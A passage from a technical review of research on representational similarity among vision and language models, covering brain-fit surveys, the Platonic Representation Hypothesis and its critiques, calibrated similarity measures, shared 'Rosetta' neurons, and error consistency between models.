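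One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs offer many clues. A network might recognise a boat by its shape or by the water around it, but it needs particular details to tell two species of flower apart. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet and could have learned features that work only on its images. Two models with a small gap in accuracy may both be poor. Still, the result shows that any link between similarity and performance depends on the images used to test it.

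### Surveys of fit to the human brain

Conwell and colleagues (2024, *Nature Communications*) tested what affects how well vision models fit human visual cortex. From a large collection of models, they compared subsets chosen to vary architecture, task or training images while holding other factors as constant as possible. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as finding that very different architectures could fit the brain about equally well, and that the variety of the training images, or "visual diet", was the most consistent influence.

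This seems to conflict with the 64-model survey, where the objective mattered most and the data seemed to matter little. Ciernik and colleagues cite Conwell and colleagues as evidence that data strongly affect similarity between models. But the brain-fit comparisons measure similarity to brains rather than between models.

The surveys also cover different ranges of training data, which affects how much of the variance in scores the data can explain. Suppose narrow training images lower a score by 0.2 and a change of objective lowers it by 0.1. If half the models in a survey have narrow data and half have each objective, independently of their data, the data account for 80% of the variance that the two factors produce. If every model has broad data, the data account for none of it, even though narrow data would still lower any model's score by 0.2. The 64-model survey is close to the second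 case because it excluded specialised datasets, so Ciernik and colleagues limit their conclusion about data to models trained on large and diverse collections.

In a controlled experiment by Raugel and colleagues, models trained on ordinary photographs fit brain data better than models trained on cell or satellite images, which also supports an effect of training data on brain fit.

Released models also tend to be well trained, which can hide differences between architectures. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* used more than 600 models with systematically varied size, data and computation, and found that brain fit rises with pretraining, then levels off. EPFL reports that models of different sizes level off at similar values. A survey of mostly well-trained models will therefore find smaller differences than one that includes models with little training.

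### The part of a network that matches the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer another reason why architecture and objective may have little effect on brain fit. They used sets of largely matched models. One set contained 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet images, another contained nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, and a third contained 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization.

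Chen and Bonner split each layer's activity into principal components and used linear regression to predict every component from the activity of each other network in the set. A component's universality is its median prediction accuracy, measured as a correlation. Most components scored near 0, so they were largely particular to one network, but a small group scored near 1. They then predicted the same components from functional MRI recordings of eight people looking at the same photographs.

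More universal components were also easier to predict from brain activity. The rank correlation between universality and brain predictability was 0.65 across architectures and 0.68 across tasks. It fell to 0.40 and 0.32 after adjusting for the components' order by variance, so variance explains only part of the relationship. Few components matched the brain while being specific to certain architectures or tasks. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal components barely changed its similarity to the brain.

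If brain fit mainly reflects this shared part, it will miss many of the differences that a direct comparison of two models can detect. Functional MRI may exaggerate the effect, because each measurement averages over many neurons and may miss finer structure. A large majority of components were also unshared in the random-start set, which serves as a baseline, so much of what is unique to a network may have nothing to do with its architecture or objective.

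Höfling and colleagues found that models that fit brain activity equally well can still differ in important ways. They compared 47 image and video models with functional MRI recordings from ten people watching short videos. In most brain regions, several models with different training data, objectives and architectures had scores practically indistinguishable from the best model's. When the researchers used linear regression to predict brain activity, the best models' scores matched or exceeded the agreement between one person's brain activity and another's.

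The researchers then applied a stricter test based on relationships between regions. Each region's activity resembles that of some regions more than others, and this pattern was highly stable from person to person. A model layer that matches a region should have the same pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores for a single region could differ sharply on it.

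### Language models at different distances

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models. Eight were encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, two were versions of GPT-2, and six were newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each sentence's token vectors in the second-to-last layer. They asked which sentences and distances the models agree on, rather than which model attributes predict similarity.

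For that purpose they introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA. It correlates the two models' distances as ordinary RSA does, but gives a weight W<sub>ij</sub> to each pair of sentences:

$$\text{NW-RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,u_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}u_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}v_{ij}^2}}$$

Here u<sub>ij</sub> is the rank of the distance between sentences i and j in the first model, minus the weighted mean rank, and v<sub>ij</sub> is the same for the second model. If all weights are 1, the result is ordinary RSA. In one version, the weight is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise.

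On 10,000 sentences of web text, agreement over all distances was about 0.53. It was about 0.31 when k was 20% of the sentences, and only about 0.10 when k was 0.5%, or 50 sentences. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models share a broad layout but agree much less about the distances between close neighbours.

The selection rule probably exaggerates this contrast. If two models were unrelated, most of the selected pairs would be close in one model and at a random distance in the other. Low ranks in one would then go with higher ranks in the other, and the expected score for small neighbourhoods would be about −0.6 instead of 0, so a score of 0.10 is further above chance than it appears.

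A second version of the measure avoids this problem by using weights that fall gradually with distance in both models, and its expected score for unrelated models is about 0. This version also gave lower agreement for nearby sentences, so the local weakness is probably real, but the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 is a poor estimate of its size.

### Sentences that share a meaning or a form

Web sentences differ in topic, wording and grammar all at once. To separate these, Wu and Khosla used a language model to write groups of 50 sentences that share one property, with 150 groups for each property. They then computed ordinary RSA within each group:

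| What the sentences share | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| The underlying task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| No single property (comparison set) | 0.48 |
| Context in a discourse | 0.46 |
| Relation between things, but not the things themselves | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Models agreed least within groups of sentences that had the same grammatical form but different words and meanings. Some of their agreement on ordinary text may therefore come from differences in form, which are absent within these groups. Models also agreed fairly well on sentences with nearly the same meaning, so their agreement is not limited to broad differences of topic.

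Another method, counterfactual RSA, tests how much altering the sentences changes the agreement between two models. For the first model, it measures the distances between the original sentences. For the second, it measures the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence. It then correlates the two sets of distances.

Changing the logical scope of a sentence lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. For example, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Reversing who did what, such as from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", had almost no effect. The tested changes to nested clauses and sentence order also had almost no effect.

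The comparison is not entirely fair, because the logical change in this example replaces a word while the reversal keeps every word. The drop was smallest in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network, which suggests that the changed words don't fully explain it. But the first model never receives the altered sentences, so the test shows only that the second model's altered representations no longer fit the first model's layout. It cannot show whether both models represent negation in the same way.

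In another test, a paraphrase lowered the two models' RSA score only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Word order therefore affects how similar the models' representations are, although swapping two nouns barely changes the score. When both models received the same lists of invented words, the score was still 0.31, so a moderate RSA score doesn't require any shared understanding of meaning.

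### What requires matched models

An average over these 16 language models cannot isolate the effect of the objective. Splitting the models by objective would not isolate it either, because the encoders are mostly older and smaller than the newest next-token models.

Developers usually release only one training run of each model, so a survey has no baseline for how much representations vary with the random seed alone. They also mostly publish successful models, so a survey may miss unusual representations from failed or abandoned runs.

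Some collections contain matched sets of models. Höfling and colleagues included 26 ResNet-50-based models trained on different tasks using the same 4 million indoor scenes. Such a set isolates the effect of the task much better than a mixed collection does, provided that training settings also match. To separate the effects of objective and data in the 64-model survey, researchers would need at least an image-text model trained on captioned ImageNet pictures and a supervised model trained on a web-scale dataset, each trained from several random initializations.

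## Whether similarity grows with capability

Much of the debate over whether models become more alike as they become more capable is about one trend in the similarity between language models and vision models. Researchers disagree about how much that trend depends on the similarity measure, the captions and the benchmark.

### The original trend

Huh and colleagues first compared their 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that solved more tasks were more similar. They trained linear classifiers on each model's representations for 19 image classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and measured similarity as the average mutual k-NN score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of scenes and k = 10.

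These groups probably differ in more than capability, because architecture, scale, data and objective vary together among the 78 models. The strongest group presumably consists mainly of large vision transformers, which would resemble one another partly because they share an architecture.

Most later work builds on Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models. They took language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision transformers of several sizes, trained with labels, captions or self-supervision. They compared the models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, averaging the token vectors of each caption and keeping the mutual k-NN score of the best-matching layers, again with k = 10.

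"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared the representations of language and vision models, scoring each language model by 1 minus its bits per byte on web text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so better predictions give a higher score. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP models, which learn from captions, were the most similar, but they became less so after further training on ImageNet labels.

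Language models whose representations were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Accuracy rose linearly with similarity on HellaSwag and more abruptly on GSM8K.

The highest image-text score was 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance and a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real differences. The trend was very weak when they measured similarity with ordinary CKA, and became clearer as they restricted CKA to fewer near neighbours.

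### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-text comparison on the same 1,024 pairs, using 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by performance, before and after correcting for chance similarity:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
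| Procrustes distance (best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The correlation of 0.86 for uncalibrated CKA is compatible with the "very weak" trend in the original study. A correlation measures how regular a rise is, not how steep, so a small but steady rise would fit both findings. Calibration lowered the correlation to 0.45, which reduced the share of the variance in CKA that the ranking explains from 74% to 20%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although a weak one may remain.

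The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Even a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The hypothesis was proposed as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because two models with the same global layout must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

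The results were similar for video. Calibrated CKA between language models and four sizes of the video model VideoMAE showed no trend with capability. Mutual k-NN rose with language model performance, but only for the two larger video models, so one weak model in a pair can apparently keep the score low.

If the disagreement about distances explains the contrast, a global measure that ignores distances should still show the trend. You et al. tested this on the same 204 pairs using their minimum spanning tree measure. After calibration, the share of links that two models' trees had in common generally rose with model size, as mutual k-NN did. The two measures also ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968), probably in part because the tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour.

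You and colleagues then required agreement on distances too. They gave each shared neighbour or link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where d<sub>X</sub> and d<sub>Y</sub> are the distances between the two inputs in the two models, each rescaled by the model's own range of distances, and τ sets the tolerance. If one distance is 20% larger than the other, the weight is 0.83 for τ = 1, 0.16 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. Tightening τ from 1 to 0.01 cut mutual k-NN from 86% to 6% of its unweighted score, and the tree measure from 83% to about 6%.

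The formula guarantees some fall of this kind. Similarity also rose less consistently with model size as the tolerance tightened, for both language and vision models, and this result is more informative. You et al. tested this with rank correlations, which would not change if all scores fell uniformly. However, scores close to zero are noisier, which could explain some of the weakening.

### How local ten neighbours are

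*Back into Plato's Cave* questions whether mutual k-NN on 1,024 pairs is a local measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a small set and may still not be very similar to it.

To test finer agreement, the researchers kept the 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the gallery, the set from which neighbours can come, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from a web collection. In the million-item gallery, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might now be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make.

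As the gallery grew to 15 million, image-text agreement between these two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of models from the same modality lost at most half of their score. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, for example, kept a score of about 0.6 with one neighbour.

With a million candidates and k = 10, better language models no longer clearly agreed more with DINOv2. The capability trend returned with k = 10,000, which is again 1% of the gallery. The original finding therefore holds for broad neighbourhoods, but there is no good evidence that it holds for very small ones.

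*Back into Plato's Cave* gives the same reply to Gröger and colleagues, who also used ten neighbours out of 1,024. It describes the local agreement that remained after calibration and the global agreement that vanished as two views of the same coarse overlap. This does not explain why calibration weakened the trend for CKA but not for mutual k-NN. The distinction between sharing neighbours and sharing distances explains that better.

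Agreement still fell when the researchers reselected the best layers for each gallery size, and when they replaced either model with one from another family. Captions of about 500 words, generated by Google's Gemini, raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Most of the matches left in the largest galleries were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter had missed.

Part of the fall may still come from the data, because in a large collection many pictures fit the same caption. To test this, the researchers added images until each caption had 12. The score for k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. This happened because an image's nearest neighbours were other images for its own caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours belonged to different images. Linear CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The comparison between two vision models cannot rule out this explanation for the larger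 galleries, since both models receive the same picture.

If missing detail causes the problem, longer captions should reduce it. For ImageNet pictures, similarity between vision and language models stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It levelled off at 83% to 92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA. When the researchers kept only the three strongest principal components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA between the two models rose from 0.55 to 0.75, so much of their agreement lies in a few high-variance directions.

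The researchers conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Among images of the same class, which differ only in finer details, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a smaller relative gap than for all the images together.

### Newer language models

*Back into Plato's Cave* also tests whether the original trend predicts the similarity of newer language models. The researchers fitted a line to 19 models from the original study, predicting similarity to DINOv2 from a benchmark score. They then applied the line to 36 newer models, using the original 1,024 image-caption pairs and k = 10, and calculated

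$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where a<sub>i</sub> is a newer model's similarity score, â<sub>i</sub> is the line's prediction and ā is the newer models' average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than simply using the average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
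| Wikitext | predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | commonsense completion | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The line kept some predictive value on the two benchmarks closest to next-token prediction but failed on the other four. It also failed on those four for newer models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning does not explain the failure. When calibrated RSA or CKA replaced mutual k-NN, R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

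A negative R² does not by itself show that similarity has stopped rising. Suppose the line predicts 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 for three newer models that actually score 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. The scores rise as fast as predicted but start lower, and R² is −12.5. The individual scores are better evidence for a plateau. On the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original set, are no more similar to DINOv2.

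The vision models in this test, four sizes of DINOv2, did not advance with the language models, so the vision model or the captions could be limiting the scores. Such tests also require access to a model's activations, which normally restricts them to models with public weights.

### More informative captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* examines the effect of the captions. It compares 21 language models, from the older BLOOMZ to newer Qwen and DeepSeek models, with the vision model DINOv3. Each test again used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, but the captions came from different collections. The Wikipedia captions are short and noisy, the CC3M captions are short and machine-written, and the DOCCI captions are long, detailed and written by people. One DOCCI caption describes a teddy bear's hat, bow, paws and eyes, the table tennis bat beside it and the light on the wall behind.

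| Captions | Correlation between similarity and MMLU accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.001 |

Similarity on the full DOCCI captions also correlated with accuracy on ARC Challenge (0.73), and calibration changed neither DOCCI result. The trend remained when a language model shortened the captions, so the researchers conclude that clean, visually informative captions matter more than long ones.

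The differences between collections are less certain than the trend on DOCCI. With 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.85, and a measured correlation of 0.46 with one from about 0 to 0.75. Several models come from the same family, so the real uncertainty is greater. The collections differ in both pictures and captions. Repeating the test on the Wikipedia images with better captions would separate the effects of the two. *Back into Plato's Cave* rewrote those captions, which raised image-text similarity, but its test of the newer models used the original captions.

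The two papers' results are compatible. A correlation across old and new models can be strong even if the newest have reached a plateau, because the older, weaker models score low on both axes. Better captions may also raise the plateau. Whether similarity still rises among the strongest language models remains unsettled.

The trend also depends on which capability is tested. Accuracy on GSM8K did not correlate significantly with similarity, even on DOCCI. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* suggests that MMLU and ARC Challenge draw on knowledge of the world that pictures also convey, while school mathematics depends less on it. In the original study, GSM8K accuracy did rise with similarity to DINOv2, but general language ability and mathematical ability may simply have improved together in those older models.

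### Agreement within one modality

The image-text scores are lower than those for two models of the same modality. On the Wikipedia pairs, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports a peak mutual k-NN score of 0.143 between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5.

An image-text score may have a practical ceiling well below 1. On DOCCI, vision models and separately trained text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, reached more than 0.3. CLIP scored 0.29, although it was trained to match images with text. CLIP can read only 77 tokens, so the researchers split long captions and averaged the pieces, but CLIP also scored lower on the shortened captions. The best jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored 0.445.

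Researchers have less thoroughly tested whether similarity grows with capability within one modality. The main test that uses a benchmark to measure capability is Huh and colleagues' comparison of 78 vision models, but its groups mix several factors. For language models, Chen and colleagues found that agreement between Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models rose with size. *Back into Plato's Cave* also found that agreement between vision models was lower when the models were small or came from different families. These results mainly concern size and family, which are only rough guides to capability.

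The probe set could also hide growth in similarity within a modality. With one ImageNet picture per class, mutual k-NN between vision models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty per class, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, because every model could then find an image's ten nearest neighbors among pictures of the same class. If even weak models can group the pictures by class, stronger models have little room to agree more.

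### Shared neurons

Whole-layer scores don't show whether individual units also become more alike. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted the matching neurons in pairs of models of similar size. They looked only at neurons in the feed-forward layers and matched them as follows:

1. Run both models on the same inputs, either about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 generated images.
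2. Align the activations, since two models may divide a text or an image differently.
3. Correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

They call the matching units "Rosetta neurons". The language models came from four families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For vision, the researchers matched image generators with models such as CLIP and DINOv2, at sizes from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. In both cases the number of shared neurons followed a power law,

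$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

where N is the number of neurons in a model and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%.

Larger released models often differ in their training too, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the count with pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. All sizes had seen the same amount of text:

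| Parameters | Neurons per model | Shared, untrained | Shared, trained | Trained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent for the trained models is 0.68. It was stable by step 25,000 of 143,000, so the amount of training text does not explain the pattern. Earlier counts of shared neurons were more erratic. The largest pair shared 9,770 neurons at step 1,000 but 3,787 at step 10,000. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar early fall in agreement between the outputs of Pythia models trained from different seeds.

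Chance does not explain the power law either. Untrained models had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with model size. The same was true of trained models when the researchers shuffled one model's inputs. However, the matching rule has no minimum correlation, so some matched neurons may be only weakly correlated. When the researchers accepted matches among each neuron's several best candidates instead of only the best one, the counts rose but the exponent barely changed.

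### Why the shared fraction falls

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by limited capacity. They assume that a network has to represent more features of its data than it has neurons. Some neurons respond almost entirely to one feature, while the remaining features are spread over neurons that each respond to several. Two networks can have matching neurons for the features in the first group, but they are likely to mix the rest differently.

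Let the features be ranked by importance, with the importance of the feature at rank r proportional to r<sup>−β</sup> for some β above 1. The isolation score s<sub>r</sub> measures how far one neuron is dominated by that feature. The network distributes isolation so as to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further helps less and less, and the limit means that the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

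At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. The value of r<sup>−β</sup>/(1 + s<sub>r</sub>) is therefore the same for all of them, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1 \quad \text{for } r<r_0$$

Features beyond the cutoff rank r<sub>0</sub> get no isolation. The sum of the scores is roughly proportional to r<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup>, so r<sub>0</sub> grows as N<sup>1/β</sup>. The number of features above any fixed isolation threshold grows at the same rate.

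Suppose β is 2, the cutoff is at rank 100, and two networks can match a feature if its isolation is at least 3. The top 50 features can be matched. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about rank 200 and the top 100 can be matched. The number of shared neurons doubles, but they make up half as large a fraction of all neurons. The feature at rank 10 also becomes much cleaner, as its isolation rises from 99 to about 399.

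The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, so the model explains the form of the law but does not predict its exponent. It also assumes that separately trained networks rank the same features in the same order, so it cannot explain why they would.

The model predicts that shared neurons should become more selective with size while the others do not, which the researchers could test. In Pythia, the shared neurons' effects on the output became concentrated on fewer tokens as the models grew, while the other neurons showed little such concentration at any size. For CLIP models, an AI judge examined the images that most activated each neuron. As model size increased, it found a single coherent feature more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest.

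Larger Pythia models also had more shared neurons for specialised text, such as code and mathematics. One shared neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responded so specifically to JavaScript that the researchers could use it to pick out the JavaScript functions in a mixed collection almost perfectly.

A falling share of matching neurons is compatible with rising mutual k-NN, because rotating a layer's representation leaves every input's neighbours unchanged but can destroy all the one-to-one matches between neurons. Researchers could test whether both trends occur together in large models by computing both measures on the same pairs of models and the same inputs.

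## Whether similar representations go with similar behaviour

Researchers can also compare two models by their answers alone. This works even for commercial models whose weights are secret, and it avoids the choice between CKA and mutual k-NN. However, different computations can produce the same answers. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list by different steps but return the same result. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this example to argue that similar errors are necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems share a strategy. Similar outputs also do not guarantee similar representations, as Nielsen and colleagues proved for the last layer.

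### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* corrects for this with error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 items right. If their errors are unrelated, they share 4 errors and are both right on 64 items, so c<sub>exp</sub> is 0.68. If they instead share 12 errors, they are both right on 72 items. Then c<sub>obs</sub> is 0.84 and κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

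Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, a κ of 0.5 would result if one model copied half of its answers from the other and produced the rest independently.

Unequal accuracies limit κ. If one model misses 5 items out of 100 and another misses 40, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if the second model misses all 5 items that the first one missed. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must therefore approach 0 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. κ is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence intervals still span about 0.2 with 400 items.

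The correction for chance also treats all items as equally hard. If two models have 95% accuracy on an easy half of a test and 65% on a hard half, with unrelated errors within each half, their κ is 0.14 purely because the same half is hard for both. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives an exact version of this point for comparisons with people, where κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's correct answers and human accuracy on each item.

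### Image networks with different objectives

*Beyond accuracy* compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with one another and with people. On silhouettes, line drawings and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but the highest agreement score (κ = 0.793) was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth by about a hundred layers. That score is probably a little high because it is the largest of many noisy scores.

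Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, extended the comparison to training objectives. They tested 8 self-supervised and 24 supervised convolutional networks on 15 datasets of altered images, with more than 130,000 human responses for comparison. Most of the self-supervised networks performed as poorly on noisy images as the supervised ones and also relied more on texture than on shape. SimCLR handled several kinds of distortion much better, perhaps because it was trained on altered images. Under heavy noise, a supervised ResNet-50 tended to classify every image as a knife, and three self-supervised networks tended to classify every image as a clock, while people spread their errors over many categories.

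The researchers reported error consistency for three of the 15 datasets. A supervised and a self-supervised network agreed as much as two networks of the same kind, and both kinds agreed far less with people. This may be compatible with Grigg and colleagues' finding that SimCLR and supervised networks have different late layers, because a self-supervised network needs a classifier on top before it can name objects. Here that classifier was trained on ImageNet labels, so it could discard differences irrelevant to those labels, much as the inserted layer did in Bansal and colleagues' stitching experiments. All eight self-supervised networks used contrastive methods, so the result does not cover objectives such as reconstruction.

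Later models weaken the conclusion that the objective hardly matters. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with 82 models, mostly restricted to those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They measured the share of images that only one model in a pair classified correctly. This share was lowest for models that differed only in their random start. It was higher for models with different training settings, and rose further with different architectures, then different objectives, then different training datasets.

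These differences made it useful to combine models. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, an image-text model, was 75.5% accurate, but their combined predictions reached 83.4%. CLIP was more confident on classes of human-made things and ResNet-50 on classes from nature.

The order of the last two steps, objective and dataset, is uncertain. Only two of the 82 models were trained with a different objective on the same data, and many of the models trained on other datasets, including CLIP and ALIGN, also had a different objective.

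Vision models trained on web-scale data still make different mistakes from people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to earlier comparisons, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

### Shared mistakes among language models

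Multiple-choice tests also show whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happened when both models were wrong, using results from two public leaderboards. They then used regression to estimate how much different attributes of a pair added:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
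| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |
| Added if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the three effects were similar in size, but "architecture" there means the software class that loads the model. Falcon3 transformers use the same class as Meta's Llama models, and many entries are fine-tuned copies of the same few released models. The 7.6 points therefore overstate the effect of a shared design alone, because they partly reflect shared weights and training data.

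The random baseline is also too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, because two models that both give the correct answer to a wrongly keyed question are counted as making the same error. If 2% of the keyed answers are wrong, those questions account for about 4% of the errors of a model with 50% accuracy, but up to 20% of the errors of a model with 90% accuracy.

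Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a chance correction into their measure of shared mistakes. Their score, CAPA, has the same form as κ but counts agreement on the answer itself, using the probabilities the models give to each option. For n questions with m options each,

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x),\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

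where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option. In the earlier example of two models with 80% accuracy and 12 shared errors, suppose there are four options and each model puts all its probability on one. If the models choose the same wrong option in 9 of the 12 cases, CAPA is 0.45. If they do so in only 4, it is 0.31. Error consistency is 0.5 either way.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

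Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the models' output probabilities without correcting for chance, showed no clear trend. Part of the rise may come from less guessing, since the weakest models probably guess on many questions and random guesses agree only by chance. The trend among the stronger bands is therefore more informative. The newest models in both studies date from around the end of 2024, so the studies cannot show whether the trend continues among today's much more capable models.

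The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. Goel and colleagues also tested the effect of architecture by comparing Falcon Mamba, a state-space model, with three transformers of similar size:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
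| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

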